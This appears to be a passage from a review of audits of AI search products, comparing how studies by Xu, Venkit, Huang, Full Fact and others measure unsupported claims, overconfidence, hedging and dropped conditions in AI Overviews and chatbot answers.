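For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and checked 98,020 of them against the pages the overviews cited.

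It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The true rate may be lower, because the team did not collect social-media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Some other pages, such as weather forecasts, had probably changed before the team saved them.

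None of these categories records a change in certainty. The checker labelled claims "vague" when the sources supported them only indirectly, and Xu and colleagues counted these as supported. In one example, an overview said the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and said how long the event usually lasts. By the same standard, "Drug X reduces relapse" might count as supported by a page that says it "may reduce relapse". The 11.0% could therefore include some strengthened claims and miss others.

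Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured support and overconfidence separately. They put 303 questions to nine AI search and "deep research" products, which search the web at length and write a report. For each statement, a model judge decided whether any of the listed sources supported it. On 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", a judge also rated how confident the answer sounded. An answer counted as overconfident if it gave only one side and received the top confidence rating.

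The two measures gave very different results:

| Product, August 2025 | Overconfident answers | Statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 11.2% | 53.6% |

GPT-5's answers had by far the best support but the second-highest rate of overconfidence, while Copilot's never sounded overconfident and rarely had support. A cautious tone therefore doesn't indicate that an answer follows its sources. The support figures are uncertain because the judge's decisions correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). The judge also gave only a yes or no for each source, so the results don't show whether an unsupported statement was invented or overstated.

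### Search answers judged by their wording

Other audits looked only at wording. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 factual questions to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory and 1.5% when it could search the web, a fall of 40%. The share was 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews but 2.2% in Perplexity, using a Grok model, so an AI product that searches the web doesn't necessarily hedge much less than a model answering from memory.

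Huang and colleagues conclude that search tools make answers more assertive than their sources warrant. Their data can't show this, because they compared the hedging in these answers with that in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, not with that in the cited pages. Dropping "perhaps" is reasonable when a search has found the date on a reliable page. They also write in the abstract that search preserved confident language, but words such as "always" and "never" fell by 30% in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search and were half as common in AI Overviews. The data support a weaker claim, that confident words fell less sharply than tentative ones.

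A confident tone is a clearer problem when the answer is wrong. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which eight AI search tools tried to identify news articles. They answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and seldom used phrases such as "it's possible". ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, according to Fortune (2025), so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without warning. The wording was poorly calibrated, meaning that it was a bad guide to whether an answer was right. The test isn't evidence of strengthening, because the tools usually hadn't found the article and so had no hedged claim to exaggerate.

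*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) looked for warnings such as "consult a doctor" in answers about pregnancy and baby care. Such warnings were uncommon, but AI Overviews included them more often than featured snippets, the short passages that Google copies from web pages. The audit did not check whether the overviews left out warnings that were in their sources. A warning also differs from a hedge, since "Drug X reduces relapse, but consult a doctor" still states the effect as certain.

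### Missing conditions

Fact-checkers can also compare an answer with a correct one. In 2026, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies against its own reference answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

Many replies were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. This is the same kind of error as dropping "in patients under 40" from the drug sentence. The consumer group Which? found similar errors in travel advice. Copilot gave the false answer that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, although only people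 travelling on a visa are required to have it.

These answers were too general, but it isn't clear whether the chatbots caused this. A chatbot may have omitted the condition when its source stated it, or it may have repeated a source that never mentioned it. Full Fact's scores also don't measure hedging separately, because one of its five criteria, transparency, combines communicating uncertainty with citing good sources and separating fact from opinion.

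The audits would treat a strengthened claim in different ways. Suppose a web page says that drug X "may reduce relapse in patients under 40" and an AI product says that it "reduces relapse":

| Audit | What it compares the answer with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The cited pages | Unsupported, or "vague" and therefore supported |
| Venkit and colleagues, support | The listed sources | Supported or unsupported, depending on how strict the judge is |
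| Venkit and colleagues, overconfidence | Nothing outside the answer | Not measured, as this is not a debate question |
| Huang and colleagues | A model's answer without search | Fewer tentative words, whatever the page says |
| Full Fact | A fact-checker's answer | An error if the correct answer includes the age limit |

### Real use and controlled tests

These studies cover things controlled tests leave out. Scientists can restore a "may" that a model deleted, or ask only for help with grammar, so how often models strengthen claims in controlled tests doesn't show how many published papers AI has made more confident. Search products also have to choose their sources, which models in rewriting tests don't have to do.

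Causes are hard to separate in real papers and products. When hedging falls across thousands of abstracts, the cause could be AI, the authors or the subject. When an AI overview states something too firmly, the cause could be the cited page, the choice of page or the model that wrote the summary. A controlled test removes most of these possibilities by giving the model a fixed text.

Researchers could combine the two approaches. For papers, they could collect authors' drafts from before and after AI editing and compare the certainty of each claim. For search products, much of the material already exists, because Xu and colleagues have released their code and data. Researchers could take the claims that their checker marked as supported and compare how certain each one sounds in the overview and on the page it cites.
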